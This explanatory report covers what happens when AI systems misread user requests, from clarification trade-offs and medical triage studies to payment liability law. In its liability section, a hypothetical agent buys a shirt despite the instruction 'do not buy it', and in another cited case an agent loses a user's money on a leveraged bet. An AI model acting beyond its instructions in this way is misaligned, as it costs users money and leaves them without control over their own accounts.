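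| Shows a preview and waits | 10 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Asks a question | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Stating the assumption is the best choice when the user can easily undo the action, but it is useless when they can't. If an assistant says "I've cancelled your 3 p.m. meeting" and shows an undo button, most people can reverse a mistake in two seconds. A similar message after the assistant permanently deletes a file only tells the user what they have lost. A preview limits the damage because the user can object before the system acts, but people will approve some wrong plans without reading them closely.

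Stating an assumption works better than asking a question only if users notice enough of the wrong guesses, which in this example means at least 56%. Users of Skantze's guide corrected just 18% of wrong guesses when the system repeated a word back. A written note may be easier to check than a spoken word, especially if the assumption is in the first line.

In the AmbigQA test, Dutta and colleagues told the model to mention its assumptions under every set of instructions, so the condition without guidance is close to a policy of answering with a stated assumption. Conversations in that condition were the shortest of the three in their table, but the simulated user often had to correct something.

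A preview can also create problems. In one task from *PersonaCUABench*, a cost-conscious user wanted to check the price before the agent sent someone a job offer. The agent drafted an offer for $1,800 and made clear that it hadn't sent it. The benchmark's automatic check gave it no credit because the offer was unfinished, and the user, who still wanted to hire the person, rated it 2 out of 5. Another agent that also stopped before sending the offer got 5 out of 5. An operator that judges agents only by completed tasks would discourage this caution.

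When the user wants information rather than an action, the system can answer two or three interpretations at once. In the earlier example, a query had three meanings, held by 60%, 30% and 10% of users. If each extra answer takes everyone 5 seconds to read and saves those who need it 60 seconds of searching again, the second answer saves an average of 18 seconds per user, well above its reading time. The third saves an average of 6 seconds, so it is barely worth including, and a fourth for 2% of users would waste time. Showing all three answers adds 10 seconds of reading, the same time a question takes, but users don't have to reply.

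A system can learn to choose among these options. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant that can ask, give one answer, or give answers for several interpretations. Its reward takes into account the number of questions and the number of words in the final answer, so the best choice depends on whether asking or giving several answers improves accuracy enough to justify the extra questions or words. A short answer matters more on a watch than on a desktop computer, and more still when the assistant has to read it aloud.

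### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these results come from simulated users, which differ from real people in ways that affect the value of a question. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative and too uniform. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

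These differences could bias a test in either direction. If a simulated user provides every detail in the first message, the system has little left to ask about, so questions look less useful than they are. If the simulated user always understands the question and answers it precisely, questions look more useful than they are. The strict simulated user that Deng and colleagues built avoids the first problem but not the second.

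Simulated users also don't get annoyed. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, acting as the customer, rated agents higher than people did, by 18% of the overall rating scale. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which limits how often an agent can interrupt, had human annotators compare pairs of conversations for the burden on the user. But the conversations were simulated, so the annotators read the interruptions without experiencing them.

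The best direct evidence on people comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before recommending a plan, and gave the other half a plan immediately. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed their choice, but some users then got a plan in which the lock would take two weeks to arrive.

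| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Average time reviewing a plan | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

People rated the questions as useful and not tiresome, with an average score of 2.8 out of 7 for extra effort. They also asked for fewer changes to the plans based on their own preferences, which suggests the questions had collected information the assistant needed. But they reviewed the plans less carefully and accepted more faulty ones.

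Their ability to tell good plans from bad ones barely changed. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people mostly became more willing to accept any plan. This is a benefit if the assistant is usually right. If 10% of its plans were faulty, questions would lead people to accept 135 more correct plans and 13 more faulty ones out of every 1,000. If half were faulty, people would accept 75 more correct plans and 65 more faulty ones.

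People were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of these plans compared with 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make that part of the task feel finished, and that people may be less critical of a plan that reflects their own choice. The study can't separate these explanations because the assistant always followed the answers it received.

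Participants were doing paid tasks with nothing personal at stake, and the review times don't include the time they spent answering questions. Someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot may be less patient, as OpenAI's explanation for removing the reasoning router for free users suggests. Two well-chosen questions are also much easier to tolerate than the repetitive questions GPT-5.4 asked when told to clarify everything.

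The results suggest that an assistant should check its own work most carefully on the points it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. Zheng and colleagues also propose showing which requirements the system has checked, or asking the user to compare the finished plan with their original request. For the smart lock, the assistant could show the delivery date and the user's deadline beside the plan.

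## What users and others lose when a request is misread

After a system acts on a wrong guess, someone has to notice the mistake, make the request again and undo what the system did, or else give up. The user does much of this work, but other people often bear part of the burden.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "cancel Thursday", meaning a meeting, and it cancels their grocery delivery and replies "Done".

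| Step | What happens | Who loses time or money |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A colleague waits in the meeting. The user finds out about the groceries when nobody delivers them. | The colleague and the user |
| Asking again | The user repeats the request in more detail and checks the result. | The user |
| Undoing | The user calls the shop, where a worker looks for another delivery slot. The shop has already packed fresh food. | The user and the shop, which pays for the worker and the spoiled food |
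| Giving up | The user buys food in person and goes back to managing the calendar by hand. | The user, and the assistant's operator if the user cancels a subscription |

The operator bears almost none of this loss. It may not even learn of the mistake, because the user complains to the shop and the assistant's log records the cancellation as successful.

The earlier rule for when to ask counted only the user's time. If the 60-second mistake in that example also takes 60 seconds of other people's time, the threshold for acting without asking rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

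### Six harms to users of voice assistants

*Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024) reports what 16 people in Pittsburgh said had happened after voice assistants misunderstood them. Most of them identified with more than one language or culture. In sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, they told a story about a frustrating experience, drew their assistant as a person, and wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter. The researchers sorted their complaints into six types of harm.

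| Harm | Example from a participant |
|---|---|
| Conflict with other people | Siri called the wrong people for a participant's grandmother, and the family blamed her. |
| Loss of service | A man went back to a paper diary after Google Assistant entered his meetings incorrectly. |
| Extra work | A woman had to "repeatedly bend over backwards" to make herself understood. |
| Harm to identity or culture | The same woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names before the assistant would call them. |
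| Physical danger | A driver couldn't make a navigation system understand her and didn't know where she was going. |
| Emotional harm | A man was dictating messages with bad news, and transcription errors added to his distress. |

The grandmother's case shows how long it can take to identify a misreading. She used Siri because she found the iPhone's screen hard to navigate. Her relatives received many calls meant for others, some at night, and told her that she must be saying the commands wrong. They learned that her commands were correct only when they visited. They replaced the iPhone with a flip phone and taught her to use speed dial, so she lost Siri after being blamed for its mistakes.

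The man with the paper diary had also missed important meetings, and his colleagues blamed him. In both cases, other people lost time and assumed the user had caused the problem. The study did not measure how much time they lost.

Wenzel and Kaufman recruited only people who had already had bad experiences with an assistant. All but one were aged 18 to 29, and most were students. The study therefore identifies kinds of harm but does not show how common they are.

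Each participant also wrote six messages they would like to get from an assistant after a misunderstanding. When they could write anything, they mostly wrote messages that made the mistake quicker to fix. For example, an assistant that had missed only the time of a lunch reminder could ask for the time instead of the whole request, or offer a choice between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. When asked for warmer messages, participants wrote apologies, jokes and compliments in which the assistant often took the blame. Several disliked the idea of a large company's product making personal remarks.

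Wenzel and Kaufman draw on these messages and earlier research in psychology to recommend that assistants accept responsibility, keep repairs short and use compliments sparingly. They also advise against complimenting the part of someone's identity that the mistake involved, such as their language. They did not test these designs on users, and they call for an experiment that does. Short repairs have the clearer benefit because they reduce the user's work. An apology may make a misreading less unpleasant, but it takes time to hear and doesn't undo a missed meeting.

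### Changing one's speech

People who repeat a request often change how they speak. For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a diary for two weeks. Participants recorded short videos and answered questions soon after using a voice product. They also re-created a bad experience and carried out a set task, such as dictating an email.

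Of the 30 participants, 28 said they had changed how they spoke to be understood, for example by speaking more clearly or avoiding slang. Changing their speech made 20 of them feel bothered, 16 frustrated and 10 angry. Of the 28, 15 agreed that they had to do it because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, and 9 disagreed.

The errors frustrated 23 participants, and about a third felt anxious. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they had spoken. The errors also affected other people. One participant's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. He wanted the assistant to say who it was calling before placing the call. Another participant sent a message that meant the opposite of what she intended, and said someone else lost a lot of time because of it.

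The figure of 28 out of 30 doesn't apply to African American users in general. From 1,865 survey respondents, the researchers selected only people who already believed that errors occurred because of the way they speak. The study had no comparison group, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a problem such as calling the wrong contact may be just as common among other users. The tests of speech recognizers described earlier are better evidence of unequal error rates, while the diaries show what people do about the errors.

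This adaptation can make a system appear more accurate than it is. If someone gives up their usual accent or avoids a relative's real name, the recognizer may get every word right. The operator's error rate then falls, but the system still can't recognize the user's normal speech, and the user has to do the extra work with every request.

### Medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

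Misreading a request about health can lead to serious harm as well as wasted time. For *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (2018), Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues had 54 people ask Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant about medical problems between December 2017 and February 2018. Participants received written scenarios about medication or an emergency and asked for help in their own words. They could keep trying for five minutes, then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause.

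People made a median of five attempts per task. They gave up or ran out of time in 226 of 394 tasks, or 57%. In 49 of the other 168, they chose an action that could have caused harm, and 27 of those actions could have been fatal.

| Assistant | Tasks | No action chosen | Action rated harmless | Action rated potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 9 | 2 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 37 | 20 |
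| Siri | 129 | 29 | 73 | 27 |

Siri led to more harmless actions and more harmful ones than the other assistants, largely because it often showed a list of web pages that people could act on. Alexa failed at most tasks, so it seldom led anyone to a dangerous decision. An operator that measured only how often users reached an answer would have rated Siri far above the others and missed the 27 dangerous answers.

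One study participant told Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid, for back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri misclassified the question as a request for an alarm, set one for 10 p.m. and named it after the back pain. The participant took the alarm as an answer and concluded that it was safe to drink until 10.

Rephrasing could also remove the most important detail. In another scenario, an elderly man grabs his chest and falls down. The participant mentioned the man's chest in the first question, but Siri garbled it. The participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down". Based on the resulting web pages, the participant suggested keeping the man still and putting pressure on any bleeding, which is advice for a fall, not a possible heart attack.

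Misreadings by the assistant caused only some of the dangerous outcomes. Bickmore and colleagues analysed 44 of them and attributed 13 to the assistant alone, 20 to the user alone and 11 to both. In nine cases, the user left out part of the scenario and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. The study tested older assistants on problems that the researchers knew were too hard for them, and nobody acted on the advice, so these figures cannot show how often people are injured.

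The study also excluded non-native English speakers because the assistants had understood so little of their speech in a pilot. These speakers probably would have lost even more time.

### Noticing that the assistant misunderstood

When an assistant repeats the question as it heard it, the user has a chance to stop before acting on the answer. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested this in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* with 32 people, who each read four medical questions aloud to simulated assistants that a researcher secretly controlled. The assistant repeated each question either correctly or in a garbled form based on Siri's real mistakes. In one garbled version, a question about asthma and blood thinners included the words "you have a bad smell". In every case, the assistant then gave potentially harmful advice.

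| What people said they would do | After a correct repetition (64 trials) | After a garbled repetition (64 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 33 | 21 |
| Look for more information | 17 | 26 |

Hearing their question repeated helped some people notice the misunderstanding, but a third would still have followed the advice even when the repeated question was obviously garbled. The study had few participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Real mistakes can also be much harder to hear, as when an assistant says "Martha" instead of "Marta".

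Hearing the assistant repeat their request correctly made people more confident in advice that was still wrong, because they took the repetition as evidence that the assistant knew what it was talking about. In trials with a short warning that the information was no substitute for a doctor, 19 of 64 people said they would contact a health professional, compared with 4 of 64 without the warning. Some participants said they would stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

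Written answers from language models may be harder still to judge. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several models' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians found clear differences in accuracy, completeness and urgency, but the laypeople rated all the models favourably and saw little difference between them. Ten people, half of them studying for a bachelor's degree, can't represent patients in general, but a patient who can't tell a good answer from a poor one has no reason to try to correct a misunderstanding.

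### Medical questions to language models

Language models understand far more of what people write than the assistants of 2018 did, but their users don't necessarily make better decisions. In the randomized study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios by naming the conditions that might be responsible and choosing a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted health websites.

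| Stage | Share in which a relevant condition came up |
|---|---|
| Model received the full scenario directly | 94.9% |
| Model mentioned it in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant named it in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information the models needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the participant's opening message was incomplete, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Models also misread some messages. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got advice from a model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

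At least as much was lost after the model had mentioned a correct condition. Models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. Better intent recognition alone would therefore have solved less than half the problem.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups chose the right level of care about equally often. Participants were imagining an illness, which limits the study. They also used models from 2024, and newer ones might help more. But the study compares the models with what people would otherwise have done, which the 2018 study of voice assistants did not.

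More recent models can still start by accepting the user's own guess about what is wrong. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent messages from four invented patients to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). One patient wrote that they were throwing up and might have food poisoning. The patient later said they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, which made the vomiting a possible sign of a life-threatening complication. All three models had answered the first message with home care advice and warnings focused on food poisoning or dehydration, and none had asked about long-term illness or regular medicines.

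In 9 of 12 first replies across the four cases, the models gave self-care advice before learning anything more. This fell to 0 of 12 when the researchers instructed them to ask the most important questions first. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines. The test was small, with one run for each combination, but it suggests that an instruction can change when a model asks questions without ensuring that it asks the right ones.

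An assistant that recommends too little care may delay treatment, while one that recommends too much sends people on unnecessary visits. Those visits take patients' time and sometimes money, and leave clinic staff with less time for others. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai found both errors in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their study as the first independent safety evaluation of the service. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

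The emergency figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from 64 answers to variations on only four cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The test also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave basic versions of the four cases to six other models. With the original format, the models recommended too little care in 17% of answers. When they could reply freely, the figure rose to 50%, but all the replies that recommended too little care still advised seeing a doctor the same day, rather than going to an emergency department immediately. In 60% of the free replies, the advice to get more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report.

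In a real conversation, the patient could supply that information and get better advice. But Hua and colleagues warn that someone in pain might stop reading before reaching the question. None of these tests followed real patients, so it is still unknown how many people have been harmed by misread requests and how much their treatment has cost.

### When a caller who gives up counts as a success

Companies that use bots for customer service often track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a person. A caller who gets the right answer and a caller who hangs up in frustration both count as contained. Suppose a company gets 1,000 calls, then makes it harder to reach its staff:

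| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 500 | 500 |
| The caller gives up | 200 | 320 |
| A person takes the call and solves the problem | 300 | 180 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 82% |
| Problems solved | 800 | 680 |

The containment rate rises by 12 percentage points because 120 more people go without help. If each call to staff costs $5, the company saves $600. It may credit the saving to a better bot, although the bot solves the same number of problems as before.

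The definition of success can greatly affect the results. On VoiceDialer, the Microsoft directory line discussed earlier, counting callers who hung up as successes would have raised the apparent success rate from 45% to 58%.

Repeat calls can distort the rate further. Someone who calls three times and hangs up each time adds three contained calls. If they reach a worker on the fourth attempt, that worker has to find out what went wrong and deal with the caller's frustration. The call takes longer, which may count against the worker if their employer measures call length.

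Asking callers whether the bot helped is not enough to fix this. People who hang up never reach the survey, and some who answer it don't yet know that something went wrong. In the simulated calls to an electricity company described earlier, more than half the callers who said their goal was met had not received what they asked for. An operator would measure this better by checking a sample of calls against what happened in customers' accounts, and by contacting some of the people who hung up. It could also count how many customers call again about the same problem within a week, although this misses anyone who has given up.

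The studies discussed here don't measure how often real companies mistake abandoned calls for successful ones, how much time call-centre workers spend correcting bots' mistakes, or how much merchants refund because of those mistakes. An outsider would need the operator's records to estimate these figures, and even those records would not include the time a customer spends on the phone with another company.

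### What faster service is worth

A bot that misreads some requests can still save people time. Suppose callers wait 10 minutes for a person, while a bot handles a call in 2 minutes. If the bot misreads a request, the caller loses another 15 minutes getting help from a person.

| Share of requests misread | Average time with the bot | Average time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
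| 40% | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60% | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

The bot saves time on average until it misreads more than about 53% of requests. But even at a 10% error rate, each person whose request it misreads spends 17 minutes instead of 10. If it misreads the same people every time, they lose time so that others can save it. Letting callers ask for a person at the start would preserve most of the benefit and let people avoid a system they know will misread their requests.

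Lower staff costs could also lead to lower prices, more likely where companies compete for customers, since a company with no rivals can keep the savings. A customer whom the bot regularly misreads might still be better off if the discount were worth more to them than the time spent correcting its mistakes.

Operators have an incentive to avoid misreadings because they pay for some refunds and lose some of the customers they frustrate. If a company saves $5 in staff time when a caller hangs up and loses $200 in profit when a customer leaves, it loses money once more than one in 40 of those callers leaves. The company can see this only if it connects the departures to the calls, and a customer who closes an account in March may not mention a call in January. The risk of losing customers is also much lower for a company whose customers have no alternative, such as the only electricity supplier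 in an area.

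## Who is liable when an agent acts on a misreading

When an agent buys something because it misread a request, someone has to pay for it. Suppose a user says "find a shirt under $30, but do not buy it", and the agent orders one for $28. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a case like this in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). The user disputes the charge, and each company involved produces its records. The operator here is the agent's provider.

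| Party | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| User | The unwanted charge, and the instruction if the chat history still contains it | Why the agent placed the order |
| Provider | The instruction not to buy, and a log of what the agent did | That anyone else ever received the instruction |
| Retailer | An order from the user's account, with valid credentials | That the user wanted this purchase |
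| Card issuer | A charge that passed its security checks | What the user told the agent |

All four sets of records can be accurate. The retailer accepted the order because the agent presented an access token, a piece of data showing that the user had given the agent access to the account. The user may have approved that access weeks earlier. The instruction "do not buy it" applied only to this task and never left the provider's system. The provider therefore holds the best evidence of the misreading, but also has the most to lose if that evidence comes out.

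### Whether the payment was authorized

The user's right to a refund from the card issuer depends largely on whether the payment was unauthorized. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, use is unauthorized if the person using the card is not the cardholder and has no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it, and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. The cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use.

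An agent has actual authority to do what the user told it to do, and apparent authority to do what an outsider could reasonably believe it may do because of something the user did. The user's instruction, "Do not buy it", ruled out actual authority for this purchase. But if the user had linked a card to the agent so that it could shop, the retailer and the card issuer had some reason to believe it was allowed to buy.

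Under the official commentary on Regulation Z, a cardholder who gives a card to a relative or coworker is liable if that person spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer to stop accepting that person's purchases. Banks seem to view AI agents in much the same way. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, a consumer report from October 2026, says that federal rules let people challenge unauthorized charges and certain billing errors, but banks warn that users may be responsible for a purchase if they authorized an AI to shop and it misunderstood them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, who calls this "the new refund trap". Painter runs an identity-verification company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his account fits the commentary.

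The user could respond that they never allowed the agent to buy anything, for example because it found a card saved in the browser, so there was no permission to exceed. They could also argue that the commentary is about people, and an agent is software. A court could treat the agent as the user's own tool, in which case the user made the purchase. It could also treat the provider as the one who used the card, then ask what the user had allowed the provider to do.

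Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, covers debit cards. Its definition of an unauthorized transfer refers only to actual authority, which seems to favor the user. But it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. If the user tells the bank after the shirt arrives, that would protect them only from the agent's later purchases.

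Credit cardholders can also dispute billing errors, such as goods that never arrive or differ from the order, but this doesn't help if the retailer sent the shirt that the agent ordered. Regulation Z separately lets cardholders raise a complaint about a purchase against the issuer, but generally only if the purchase cost more than $50 and was made in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. The shirt cost too little to qualify, and the retailer did nothing wrong.

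| What happened | Likely treatment of the credit card charge |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card number | Unauthorized |
| The retailer sends a different shirt from the one ordered | Billing error |
| The user asks the agent to buy a white shirt, and it buys a blue one | Authorized, despite the agent's mistake |
| The user tells the agent not to buy, and it buys | Probably authorized if the user had linked the card for shopping, but open to argument |

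### Whether the user has to keep the shirt

The user may also argue that there was no contract with the retailer, but the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) recognizes contracts formed by software even when nobody reviews what the software does. Nearly every US state has adopted this 1999 model law. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says it is well settled that shopping agents can form contracts for their users under it. Courts can't impose damages on the agent itself, so responsibility has to fall on a user, developer, platform or other legal entity, as the law firm Gamma Law explains in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

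The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) has a rule for errors that individuals make when dealing with someone else's software. For example, if a shopper types 11 shirts instead of 1 on a retailer's site and the site gives no chance to correct the order, the shopper can cancel if they notify the retailer promptly, follow its instructions for returning the goods, and haven't benefited from them. The rule doesn't cover a misreading by the user's own agent, because the user made no error and the software that did was working for the user.

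UETA leaves other errors to ordinary contract law, which rarely releases a buyer because of the buyer's own mistake unless the seller knew or had reason to know of it. The user could still argue that the agent had no authority to form the contract. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, advises retailers to find ways to verify an agent's authority, because a contract binds the user only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. The firm also recommends that retailers' terms of purchase cover authority and liability for agents' orders.

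Under current US rules, the user will probably pay first. The simplest way to get the money back is to return the shirt under the retailer's policy, though the user would have to send it back and perhaps pay the postage. If the retailer doesn't accept returns, the user could claim against the provider for negligence or breach of contract, but few people would sue over $28.

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the instructions and loses the money on a leveraged bet. The article says that nobody currently has to repay the user. That goes too far, because a court could still hold the provider liable, but the user would have to sue and prove the case.

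### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to give retailers and card issuers some of the evidence they lack. It records the user's approval in a mandate, a cryptographically signed digital document. The signature shows who approved the mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

When Google announced AP2 in September 2025, it described two ways to approve a purchase. If the user is present, the agent shows them a cart, and they sign a mandate for those items at that price. If the user wants the agent to buy something later without them, they sign a mandate that sets conditions such as a maximum price. The agent can then make any purchase that meets the conditions.

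A mandate could have prevented the original mistake. If the provider had turned the request into a signed rule that allowed searching but not buying, the retailer could have checked the rule at checkout and refused the order, even though the agent's access token was valid. But the provider's software first has to translate the user's words into that rule, and this translation is another guess about intent:

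1. The user asks the agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it.
2. The software translates this as "item: shirt; maximum price: $30; purchase: allowed".
3. The user glances at a summary, sees "shirt" and "$30", and approves it.
4. The user's device signs the mandate.
5. The retailer verifies the signature, confirms that a $28 shirt meets the conditions, and accepts the order.

Every check after the second step succeeds. The mandate proves that the user approved a purchase, but not that they asked for one. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) makes the same objection to signed mandates in general. A signature can show what a user authorized, but not whether the agent interpreted their preferences correctly or acted in their interest.

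The mandate could even weaken the user's case. If the user denies having authorized any purchase, the issuer can point to a signed approval, and the provider can argue that the user should have read it. But people do miss mistakes when they review an assistant's plans, as participants did in a study by Zheng and colleagues.

Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request alongside the structured version, so that an investigator can compare them. The provider, retailer and payment service would all record the same reference number, and each would store its records in a form that reveals later changes. The user would also get a plain-language receipt. In the shirt case, these records would show that the translation was wrong but not who should pay for it, because AP2, as Stuff notes, doesn't assign the loss. AP2 also doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

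The comparison becomes harder when the request is less exact. Wagman imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a vacation for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. The wrong weekend is a slot error that a good record could prove. The hotel is a matter of judgment, unless the family said how close to the beach they wanted to be. Wagman therefore wants mandates to include the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". But a longer mandate takes more effort to check and gives the software more to translate.

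Government standards for these records may take time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper on agent identity and permission in February 2026, but the first project it proposes covers agents working inside organizations. The paper leaves consumer agents that deal with several companies for possible later work.

### What shopping agents and card networks promise

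The main shopping services differ more in how they approve purchases than in who pays for mistakes. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve the card's existing dispute rights. These rights may provide a remedy in some cases, but they don't make clear who bears the loss when a merchant delivers exactly what a mistaken agent ordered.

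The approval step probably protects users more than the terms do. In the shirt case, ChatGPT would have had to show the order to the user, who could have declined it. Wagman expects this step to disappear because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster. Amazon already has a tool that can buy a product automatically when its price falls far enough, as KSL reporters found when they tested it. The user approves that purchase in advance, so a misread product or price could go unnoticed until the order confirmation arrives.

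Card companies also handle agent purchases differently. Visa is building payment systems for agents that include spending limits and approval controls. A $30 limit would not have stopped the agent from buying a $28 shirt, but a required approval would have. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The article doesn't give the conditions, so coverage of the shirt is uncertain. Protection for purchases that differ from the user's instructions should include it, but protection limited to certain approved agents might not.

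Providers and retailers can also agree by contract who will pay. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. A contract that makes the retailer pay for the provider's mistakes can help the provider recover its money, but it can't remove the user's claim.

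A retailer may refuse to let an outside agent use its site. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity AI's shopping agent from logging in to users' Amazon accounts, which it had been doing with the users' permission but not Amazon's. By June, the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, large retailers will be able to insist on their own agents or set conditions for others, which could include making the provider pay for its agent's mistakes.

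### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the limits of precedent

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot concerns wrong information rather than misread intent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, a man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow applications after the trip.

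Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and that customers have no duty to check one against the other. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

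The chatbot had interpreted the question correctly but given a wrong answer, so the tribunal didn't have to decide who pays when a system misinterprets a request. The decision isn't binding on other courts, even in Canada. Its reasoning would apply most naturally to a company whose own agent misreads a customer, such as an airline bot that cancels the wrong flight. In the shirt case, however, the agent acted for the buyer and belonged to a company other than the retailer.

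A California law, AB 316, has ruled out a defense similar to Air Canada's since January 2026. A company that builds, alters or uses an AI system can no longer answer a lawsuit by blaming the harm on the system's own autonomous actions. A provider sued over the shirt could still deny that it had been careless or that the user had lost anything.

Other US cases are testing who is responsible. A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, a maker of human resources software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its product was defective. Neither case involves an unwanted purchase, and the lawsuits over accidental recordings by Siri and Google Assistant settled before trial.

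### Bills in Congress

The bill closest to the shirt case is the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would require large platforms to admit registered agents chosen by their users. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* says that the June draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. In return, agents would have duties like those of a trustee. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) justified these duties by citing agents' access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

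An analysis of the bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes duties to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep records that others can audit. Users could not waive these duties. An agent that bought the shirt would almost certainly have broken the duty to follow instructions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek penalties and remove the provider from its register. But the bill doesn't settle whether the user, retailer, platform or provider bears the loss from an unauthorized purchase, or when an agent can legally bind its user.

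Two details could weaken these protections. A provider certified by a recognized body would be presumed to have complied unless someone proved otherwise. The bill is also written for agents that enter a platform through a separate interface, so it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to be the user. Warner has separately asked the Treasury Department for rules on agents in financial services, according to Biometric Update.

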